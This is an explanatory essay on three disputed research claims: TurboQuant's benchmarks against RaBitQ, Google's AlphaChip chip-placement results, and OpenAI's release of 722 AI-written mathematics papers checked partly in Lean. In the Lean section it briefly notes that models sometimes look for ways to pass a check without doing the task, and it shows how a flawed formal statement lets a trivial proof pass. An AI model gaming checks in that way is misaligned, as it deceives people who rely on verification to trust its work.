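TurboQuant is reported to be 1.7 million times as fast as RaBitQ on vectors with 1,536 coordinates. Both methods rotate a vector and round the result. RaBitQ also searches for the best code, but that shouldn't take a million times as long, so the first thing to check is whether the two tests used comparable equipment.

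The authors wrote that their experiments used one A100 GPU, that RaBitQ had no fully vectorised code and could not use a GPU, and that it ran more slowly on an ordinary processor. They did not say that they had used a single core, or that they had run their own Python translation instead of the C++ program that Gao's team had released. Gao quotes a May 2025 email in which Daliri confirms that they used a single core and that "multiprocessing was indeed disabled". Python programs are often far slower than the same programs in C++, and RaBitQ's released code used several cores by default. A fairer test would have run both methods on the same processor, using the best available code for each. Engineers have since built a search system that runs RaBitQ on GPUs, so the method can use a GPU and had only lacked the software.

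TurboQuant's own time looks odd as well. If the table covers the 100,000 vectors used elsewhere in the experiment, an ordinary rotation of vectors with 3,072 coordinates requires

2 × 100,000 × 3,072² ≈ 1.9 trillion operations

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations a second, so it needs at least 0.006 seconds for that, almost three times the reported 0.0021. The researchers may have used the randomised Hadamard transform, a faster kind of rotation that Ben-Basat and colleagues say the TurboQuant authors recommend in practice. Or they may have stopped the clock before the GPU had finished, a common mistake in timing GPU code.

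Daliri's answer that speed is not central is about half right. The theorems and the LongBench scores don't depend on how long RaBitQ takes. Product quantisation needs time to learn a code from the data, so TurboQuant would keep some speed advantage over it on equal hardware. But Zandieh and colleagues have promoted TurboQuant partly on its speed. Their abstract on ICLR's website still ends with the indexing time of "virtually zero", and Zandieh and Mirrokni wrote on the blog that TurboQuant set "a new benchmark for achievable speed".

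### Re-tests by rivals

Daliri complained about the timing, and Gao did go public late, but Gao says he had objected privately ten months earlier. The timing may be evidence about motives, but it doesn't change how many cores the researchers used.

Gao has a stake, since more credit for RaBitQ means more credit for him. So do the people behind both re-tests of April 2026. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (2026), the RaBitQ side's technical note, compares the methods under identical conditions. It reports that TurboQuant did worse in most tested settings of inner-product estimation, search and cache compression. The team also could not reproduce several of the published running times and search results when it ran the released TurboQuant code in the stated configuration. A failed reproduction is easier for others to check than a general ranking, which can depend on which settings the testers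 choose.

Ben-Basat and colleagues go further in their note, arguing that the plain version of TurboQuant is a special case of EDEN. Both methods rotate the vector, round each coordinate to the same levels and rotate back. EDEN then multiplies the result by a scale S, calculated for each vector, whereas TurboQuant in effect fixes S at 1. The choice of S makes little difference to the squared error. By the critics' own figures, the best S reduced the error for vectors of 128 numbers by 0.13% with 1 bit and by 2.25% with 4 bits, and the gap narrows as vectors get longer.

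The unbiased versions differ much more. Ben-Basat and colleagues say that EDEN with 2 bits is more accurate than TurboQuant with 3, and simple arithmetic confirms this. If D is the squared error of plain rounding, choosing S to remove the bias raises the error to about D/(1 − D) for long vectors. With 2 bits, D is 0.117, so EDEN's error is 0.117/0.883, or about 0.13. TurboQuant with 3 bits also uses 2 bits for rounding, but it uses the third to apply QJL to the rounding error, which gives an error of (π/2) × 0.117, or about 0.18. Dividing each figure by d gives the error in an inner product. The 0.18 figure comes from Zandieh and colleagues' own theorem.

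Elastic, a commercial rival that sells search software with its own compression method, reports searches 10 to 40 times faster than TurboQuant's on ordinary processors. That may be true, but Elastic chose the test for its own product, much as the TurboQuant researchers did in 2025.

### Tests by outsiders

People with no claim to the idea found more practical problems, starting with the use of the last bit. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) compares using that bit for rounding with using it for QJL, which estimates the error left over after rounding. Taking a bit away from rounding multiplies the squared error by 4, and QJL's estimate has a variance factor of π/2. The resulting variance is 2π, or about 6.3, times as large as if the bit had gone to rounding. In simulations, rounding alone did better in nearly every case. The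 exception was data with many extreme values in 1,024 dimensions, so the paper's statement that no dimension justifies QJL is a little too strong.

*OScaR* (2026) left QJL out of its implementation because it lowered performance. The chip maker AMD also left it out, because it added complexity and running time without improving accuracy. That leaves the plain version, which Ben-Basat and colleagues identify with EDEN. In the *OScaR* tests on three models that read images, this version did about as well as KIVI, a 2024 method that Zandieh and colleagues had reported beating. It scored 501, 847 and 828, compared with 488, 851 and 813 for KIVI.

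Others struggled to obtain the published accuracy. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that implementers left the first two and last two layers of the model uncompressed in order to match it. In a model with 32 layers, this raises the average from 3.5 bits to

(28 × 3.5 + 4 × 16) / 32 ≈ 5.1 bits

and lowers the compression from 4.6-fold to about 3.2-fold. Tim Dettmers (2026), a well-known researcher on low-precision models, wrote on X in May that he and others could not replicate the paper at all. He gave no details in the post, so it counts for less than a published test.

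The broadest independent test comes from Red Hat engineers who work on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (May 2026), Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested the method on four models with 30 billion to over 200 billion parameters. They compared it with an uncompressed 16-bit cache and with FP8, an 8-bit number format that recent GPUs handle directly.

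| Cache format | Capacity relative to 16-bit | Loss of accuracy | Throughput relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2× | Negligible | About 100% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4× | Negligible | 75–80% |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | Up to 3.4× | 1–4 points on most tests | About 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | Up to 3.7× | Up to 20 points | 66–73% |

The 3-bit results contradict the Google blog post's claim of no accuracy loss and negligible extra running time. They are weaker evidence against the paper's claim, which covered 3.5 bits, a smaller model and LongBench. But even at 4 bits, scores fell by a point or more on most of the new tests, so "quality neutrality" does not seem to carry over to harder tasks such as competition mathematics.

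Kurtić and colleagues did find that TurboQuant helped when a burst of requests filled the memory of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some users of the uncompressed version would have waited about 17 seconds for the first word, compared with under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant. But FP8 cut the wait to 1.3 seconds, and the team recommends FP8 as the default.

### The paper's standing since the dispute

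Gao posted a comment on OpenReview, which cannot force a correction, and sent ICLR's chairs a second complaint with a file of evidence. Neither ICLR nor Google appears to have announced a finding or a correction since.

The dispute has not stopped people from using TurboQuant. RyanCodrai's *turbovec* is an open-source search index built on it. Mellor (2026) reports in *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression* that the database company Qdrant sells a compression scheme based on it. Researchers still treat it as a standard baseline, as in the November 2026 paper *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems*.

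Google is also still developing TurboQuant. *GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes a search library with a two-level form of it that comes close to full precision with 2.6 times less memory. Rotating and rounding evidently works. Criticism has most weakened the speed comparison with RaBitQ and the claim that the key steps were new.

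## A method outsiders could not run: Google's chip-placement claim

RaBitQ's developers could download TurboQuant's code and time it themselves, but for years nobody outside Google could do the same with a chip-design method that the company's researchers announced in April 2020. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) claimed that their program could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, with results that were "superhuman or comparable". *Nature* published a revised version in June 2021, and Google named the method AlphaChip in September 2024. Critics have since tested the released version on public designs, and the two sides still disagree about what those tests prove.

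### How the method places macros

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that they don't overlap and there is sensible room for the cells and wires. Short wires save power and help signals arrive on time.

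Commercial software then places the cells, routes the wires and measures the finished layout. This can take up to 72 hours, so placement programs usually work with a quick estimate, half-perimeter wirelength. For a group of connected components it is

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

If three connected components sit at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8.

Programs have placed chip components for decades. Simulated annealing, from the 1980s, moves and swaps components at random. It keeps changes that improve the layout and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, but does so less often as the run goes on. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.

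Google's program plays placement like a board game. It divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time, largest first. When all the macros are down, a simple model of springs positions clusters of standard cells, and the program receives a score:

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how crowded the components are. The score with its sign reversed is called the proxy cost, because it is used in place of the slow measurement of a finished layout. Over many thousands of attempts, reinforcement learning makes the moves that led to good scores more likely.

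The program's main selling point was that it could learn from earlier chips. In a first stage called pre-training, the researchers trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips (TPUs). They then adjusted it to each new block for up to six hours. Much of the later argument is about the pre-training.

### The evidence in *Nature*

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the researchers compared their method with RePlAce and with Google's human designers on five TPU blocks. These are the lengths of wire, in metres:

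| Block | RePlAce | Human designers | Google's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.14 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 18.84 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 27.37 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 31.83 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

The method used 2% to 6% less wire than the humans on three blocks and about the same on the other two. RePlAce used the least wire on three blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for blocks 1 to 3 unusable because signals would arrive too late or the wires would be too crowded. The results roughly support their description of their own layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, although the total lateness of signals was worse than in the humans' layouts on three of the five blocks.

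All of this depends on the baselines. Google's researchers ran RePlAce themselves, on circuits whose standard cells they had grouped into clusters. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and former University of Michigan professor, objects that RePlAce's developers built it for unclustered circuits (*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, 2024). He adds that the six hours exclude pre-training, and that Google's paper does not describe the human designers' experience or effort. Groeneveld's slides for the 2022 ISPD conference on chip layout put "?!?" after the claim that manual placement takes six weeks.

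### What Google withheld and when it released the rest

In 2021 readers could get neither the program nor the TPU blocks. The paper offered the code "upon reasonable request", as Communications of the ACM (2023) reported, and withheld the blocks as confidential. It gave no results for commercial placement software, whose licences generally forbid published comparisons. It did compare the method with simulated annealing, but Markov notes that this comparison left out the measurements of finished layouts given for RePlAce and the human designers.

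| Date | What Google released | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Preprint | Code, chip blocks |
| June 2021 | *Nature* paper | Public code, chip blocks |
| January 2022 | Main code, called Circuit Training | Pre-trained model, chip blocks, source code for two components |
| June 2022 | Code for grouping standard cells | The same |
| August 2024 | Model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | Chip blocks, source code for two components |
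| By February 2025 | Scripts for pre-training | The same |

The two components calculate the proxy cost and position the standard cells. Google supplies them as compiled programs, which others can run without being able to read the source code. According to Markov, the annealing program was still missing in late 2024.

The missing code was a good sign that nobody could check the claim, but not that the claim was false, because Google had ordinary reasons for the delay. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say in *That Chip Has Sailed* that preparing the release took over a year, including checks on export controls and a replication by another Google team. The chip blocks also belong to a multi-billion-dollar product. Secrecy about a method does less harm when outsiders can check its output. They can check the proofs in OpenAI's mathematics papers, but they can't score a chip layout without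 the confidential circuit.

Chip designers customarily get round this problem by running their private programs on public test circuits. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that they do this because everybody in the field has a "secret sauce". The *Nature* paper included some results on Ariane, a public processor design, but none on the standard test sets. Google's researchers used one such set, from a 2015 contest, in a 2021 follow-up paper, though Markov notes that the circuits in that set have only a handful of macros each. Madden averaged the wiring on 18 test chips, using UCSD's results for Google's method, and found that Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, while annealing needed 17% more than RePlAce. Google and DeepMind did not supply benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them, according to the magazine's article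 *Updates Spark Uproar*.

### Two re-tests by Kahng's group

Andrew Kahng of UCSD had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary in the same issue. His group then spent about a year working out the missing parts, with help from Google engineers. The group's preprint, now called *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), first appeared in February of that year. The group trained Google's code from scratch on three public processor designs, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre version (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing technology). Human experts and annealing did better than Google's method in most cases.

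Markov's November 2024 article combined this study with *Stronger Baselines*, an internal Google study that had found that a better annealing program beat the method on 17 public circuits. He concluded that the *Nature* paper had not improved on existing methods.

That same month, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that Kahng's group had not run their method as *Nature* described it. They said the group had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training early and chosen outdated test chips. Kahng's group repeated the study with these complaints in mind, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025. This time the group started from Google's pre-trained model and added versions of the designs based on an academic model of 7-nanometre technology. It also improved its annealing program, which now ran 80 searches at once and regularly replaced the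 worst with copies of the best eight.

The table gives the length of the finished wiring in the 7-nanometre versions, with AlphaChip's set to 1:

| Design | Macros | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence's commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

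Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine combinations of design and technology, and annealing did so in seven. But AlphaChip reached a lower proxy cost than annealing on all three versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. It also had less total lateness in five of the nine cases according to the results table, or six according to the paper's text.

AlphaChip was much more expensive. It ran for 64 hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, using a cluster that would cost $33.06 an hour to rent, or about $2,100 in all. Annealing took 11.2 hours at $3.21 an hour, or about $36, and the Cadence tool finished in 20 minutes.

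The gap in wirelength is too large to be chance. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, nine runs of Google's method from scratch averaged 1,007,760 micrometres of wire, with a standard deviation of 14,651. Ten annealing runs averaged 898,260, with a standard deviation of 4,984. Timing results varied far more from run to run, so small differences in lateness mean little.

### How the objections stand up

Goldie and colleagues compared leaving out pre-training to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They said that on Ariane, a program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six. Kahng's group answered that in 2023 Google had released neither the trained model nor its training data, and that Google had written in its own instructions that results from scratch were comparable to or better than the paper's. That was a fair excuse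 at the time, but in the group's later data, pre-training shortened BlackParrot's wiring by 31% at 45 nanometres and by 22% at 7, so the first study understated the method's performance. AlphaChip still trails in the table above, which includes pre-training.

The complaint about computing power is weaker. The first study used 8 GPUs instead of the 16 in *Nature*, and 26 programs instead of 512 to generate practice layouts. For the second study, Kahng's group increased the programs to 256 but kept the 8 GPUs, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended such a set-up. According to that paper, extra programs mainly save time, so the group allowed longer runs.

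The group had also stopped training early in the first study by the usual standards of machine learning. Goldie and colleagues pointed to four designs whose training curves had not levelled off. The critics replied that Google's instructions did not mention training until the curves were flat, and they later trained for 400 rounds, twice the recommended 200. Longer training doesn't always help, because Google's program sometimes failed outright. Two runs with the same machine, circuit and random seed could end differently.

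The 45-nanometre test chips were a poor stand-in for modern TPUs, but the 7-nanometre versions largely resolve this complaint. Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later. The critics therefore tried the 2019 version of Cadence's software on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's.

One of Markov's more serious charges was that Goldie and colleagues at Google had relied on an undisclosed step, in which commercial software supplied starting positions for all the components. The *Nature* paper should have mentioned the step, but they were right that their method did not rely on it. In Kahng's first study, the step had improved key results by 7% to 10%. Goldie and colleagues said that it only helped to balance the clusters, and they found no loss without it on one TPU block. Kahng's second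 study also found no benefit, and the wiring came out 5% shorter without the starting positions.

The critics' objection to the proxy cost has held up better. Kahng's group took 30 layouts by Google's method and compared their proxy costs with the finished results. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.09 for total lateness. Of two layouts picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost had less wire about 70% of the time but less lateness only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected that a similar test in the first study excluded layouts with high proxy costs, and a narrow range does lower a correlation. The comparison with human layouts avoids this problem. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, the experts' proxy cost was 31% worse than AlphaChip's, yet their layout had 27% less wire and a quarter of the lateness.

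### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of deadlock in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. He had followed physicists who tried to repeat Joseph Weber's detection of gravitational waves, reported around 1970. A good detector was one that would find the waves if there were any, but the physicists could not agree on whether there were any. When a detector recorded nothing, Weber's supporters could blame the detector, and his critics could say it had worked properly. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It does not arise when everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins also studied people who built a new kind of laser, and they knew they had built it properly when it worked.

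The chip dispute had the same structure in 2023. Each side judged the experiment by Kahng's group partly by whether it had produced the expected answer. Those who believed AlphaChip was better than human designers took the poor results as evidence that the group had run it badly, while those who doubted this thought the group had run it well enough and that the missing pre-training was a detail.

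Shared code and public test cases make it possible to check whether a replication was competent without first deciding who is right. Google's published results for the 7-nanometre Ariane work out to a proxy cost of 0.787 (lower is better). Kahng's group obtained 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with Google's pre-trained model. Both results beat Google's own, so it is hard to call the replication incompetent, and its comparison with annealing on the same circuit is meaningful. Annealing scored 0.750 with an estimated 14% less wire.

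Google's researchers had also said that the method worked in production on blocks with over 500 macros. The group joined four copies of Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros. AlphaChip took 189 hours on this circuit, while simulated annealing took 10 hours. Annealing again achieved a better proxy cost and shorter wires.

Results on Ariane cannot fully settle the dispute. Its 133 macros are all the same size, and a defender can say that AlphaChip's advantage appears only on circuits like the TPU blocks it trained on. Only Google can test that. Releasing disguised versions of a few TPU blocks would probably do more to resolve the question than publishing more papers.

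The same standard applies to the critics. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the first study's 45-nanometre results and did not get them. For the second study, Kahng's group published its code, scripts and data, and outside researchers have repeated the annealing results.

### Interests and accusations

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own paper, and Dean is also defending his employer. Kahng helped to develop RePlAce, the method that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov was a co-author of *Stronger Baselines* and a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither in his article. If so, his cross-check of "separate" studies was less independent than it looked, and he should have told readers. These undisclosed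 ties would not affect the measurements that Kahng's group published.

Google declined to publish *Stronger Baselines*. An internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions, according to a court declaration quoted by Goldie and colleagues. In 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a manager who had worked on the study. The company said that colleagues had accused him of harassing behaviour, as Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) reported. He sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged scientific misconduct. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's statement that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud, whereas Markov says that the allegations still stand. The public experiments show that AlphaChip often loses to other methods on public designs, but they can't settle whether there was fraud,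 because this could be true even if every number in the *Nature* paper was reported honestly.

### What *Nature*'s reviews settled

*Nature* assessed the paper twice. Kahng was Reviewer 3 in the first review and, according to Markov, asked for results on public test circuits. The journal published the paper without them. Kahng's commentary called the results seemingly magical and urged others to replicate them. He changed his mind after trying to do so himself, when his group ran the program and learned what a careful expert could not have learned from the manuscript.

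On 20 September 2023, the journal added a note warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a message in which an editor told the authors that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the note and published an addendum in which the authors gave more detail about the method and a result from one more TPU block.

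This is decent evidence that the editors and their advisers found no serious misreporting. It is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats annealing or commercial software, because the addendum contained no tests on public circuits. Kahng's second study also passed peer review, so both sides can now cite a journal paper.

### Use in Google's chips and the research that followed

Google's best answer to its critics is that it uses the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in the Axion processor. They also describe a blind internal trial on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, in which their method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If Google's method and the first program were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 in Google's favour would occur only about 2.5% of the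 time. But outsiders can't inspect the trial, and Markov notes that Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google got better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper.

Markov suggests that Google may be using its own inferior product on blocks where quality hardly matters. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs matter far more to Google than a research paper does. They have a point, because engineers would be unlikely to use a harmful tool in more blocks with each generation. But the block counts come from Google, and they show only that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, not that they were better than another program's.

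The main evidence that anyone outside Google has used AlphaChip comes from the chip company MediaTek. According to a statement in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, MediaTek extended the technique and combined it with "the industry's best practices". The statement gives no measurements and does not separate AlphaChip's contribution from that of the other practices. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published case of outsiders reproducing the *Nature* paper's claims.

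Research on the approach continues. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, write that such methods often fall short of expert layouts, mainly because the reward concentrates on wirelength. Their program instead learns a reward from finished expert designs. Rewards based on wirelength are still common because measuring complete layouts during training takes too much computation. *DiversePlace* (2026), a November preprint on training programs to place macros, describes half-perimeter wirelength as the usual objective.

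## Proofs released without the method: OpenAI's mathematics papers

OpenAI published its mathematics results but little about how it had obtained them, nearly the reverse of what Google had done with AlphaChip. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Readers can check the proofs from the manuscripts, but they would need much more information to judge the model.

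OpenAI began training this model on 28 August and credited it with solving more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down and carries a $1 million prize. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* that the company ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve it. The October results needed far less computing, with the average one taking about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

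Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. They classed 78 results as counterexamples, in which one example refutes a general statement. Most of the rest are general proofs.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all these zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had ruled out only a thin, narrowing region at each edge. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, that is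 an error of around 10⁷⁰ in a total of more than 10⁷⁷, ignoring smaller factors.

### Three withdrawals in a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. Some are harmless, but an argument that needs two equal terms to cancel fails if they add instead. This one invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. One of the withdrawn papers was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes.

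OpenAI explained the gap in each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. Its account of OpenAI's notice does not identify who found the sign error, so it is unclear whether an outside reader caught in a day what the company's own checks had missed, or an employee found it because OpenAI was still checking the papers after publishing them.

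OpenAI's spokesperson called this an iterative process, like that for other research manuscripts. Leech and colleagues also regard repairs as normal in difficult mathematics. The three papers are 0.4% of the 722, and adding the 14 revised ones makes 2.4%, but neither figure is an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 papers in a week.

A single mistake can also undermine several papers, because a model that works quickly through related problems can use one new result as a step towards the next. Another manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other papers from the same release. At least four papers cite the zeta-function result.

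None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post mentions no other withdrawals.

### Judging the theorems and judging the model

A theorem's truth does not depend on how anyone found it. Mathematicians rarely list the problems they failed to solve, and referees don't ask them to. But the claim that a model can solve open problems is experimental, and its meaning depends on the procedure, how often the model failed and how much people helped.

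Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt. If it gets 100 independent attempts at every problem, and someone can reliably recognise a correct proof, it will solve

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of the problems. With one attempt each, it will solve 1%. A reader who sees only the successful proofs can't tell these situations apart.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained the day after the release that OpenAI had disclosed none of this. He objected to its vague references to the "same procedure" and an "unreleased model", and wrote that such a report "would never pass peer review". He wanted to know whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked back and forth with Lean. He also said outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the training.

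Marcus wrote the post in a hurry before a flight and was wrong about the failure rate. OpenAI said in its announcement that its repository included statistics on attempted problems. By 7 October, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) had reported the total of about 4,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported from the company's account that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

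| What readers might want to know | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Usual procedure | One prompt to one agent |
| Wording of the prompts | For ten results |
| The model's reasoning | Summaries for the same ten |
| Computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average |
| Architecture and training data | Nothing in the announcement |

The model therefore made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9%, and fully solved about 6%. A 9% success rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but Leech and colleagues point out that it is much lower than the 45% OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement. The two lists of problems may have differed in difficulty, and readers can learn little from a percentage without knowing how the problems were chosen.

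Using a single prompt makes it unlikely that a mathematician steered the model step by step. Marcus's question about Lean remains open, because an agent working alone can write, test and discard many drafts before it returns a proof. Readers also can't check whether the unpublished prompts contained hints, such as a promising method or a relevant paper. OpenAI says that it did not get the zeta-function result by its standard procedure, so the most famous paper in the release is poor evidence of what one prompt can do.

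Failed attempts also raise the cost per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the unsuccessful attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each one on which the model made progress. Even $11,000 is much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it announced ten results by an internal version of a model called Astra and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed at once that it had not said how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of 2%, and if every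 attempt had cost the full $2,000, the average cost per solution, including failed attempts, would have been $100,000.

These gaps make it harder to predict how the model will do on its next 4,000 problems, and harder still to predict how it will do in other fields, but they are no reason to doubt the proofs. Marcus thought the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might just combine Lean with machine-made training data in a subject where a computer can check the answers. The proofs are consistent with both possibilities. Training with automatically checked rewards, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, is easiest where a program can recognise a right answer, and very few subjects have a checker as reliable as Lean.

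### What a Lean check establishes

No mathematician can personally check every result they use, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a proof-checking program that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is meant to relieve it. Someone rewrites a theorem and its proof as code, which is called formalisation, and Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean rejects a proof with a missing case or a false cancellation, however convincing the prose is, whereas software that reviews ordinary papers only assesses whether the argument seems correct.

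About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. The Xena blogger disagrees both with people who think this settles the matter and with people who think it means little. The sceptics have a reason for their view. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through, and de Moura published an analysis of it in August 2026. Models also sometimes look for ways to pass a check without doing the task. But a bug in the checker is much rarer than an error in an unchecked 199-page argument. A proof that passes deserves acceptance if it proves the right statement.

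Lean treats the statement and the proof as separate things, and it cannot know what the human author meant to state. The Xena post gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a mistake in it:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, though it looks right, because the natural numbers in Lean include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation holds. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. The correct version must require a, b and c to be positive.

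This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a one-line proof of any claim about all primes, because there would be no counterexamples.

The statements are harder to compare in some subjects than in others. The zeta-function theorem takes nine lines of Lean to state and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery there, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom recently formalised it, and the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000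 lines of machine-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

The strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had dropped one of the exceptional groups from the list, the theorem would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But a proof doesn't rule out the opposite mistake, because a list that includes too much makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

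Some of OpenAI's Lean code doesn't include the main result of the paper it accompanies. According to the Xena post, this is true for around 38 of the 290 theorems that come with code, or 13%. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the blogger's impression is that it published while some formalisations were incomplete. Still, a reader who sees "includes Lean code" next to a famous conjecture will probably assume that a computer has checked the proof.

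Someone other than the authors also has to compile the code by running Lean on it. For most projects this is routine. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it sent the blogger 13 million lines of code, and an ordinary machine ran out of memory compiling them. The blogger declined to comment on the result until Anthropic provided temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

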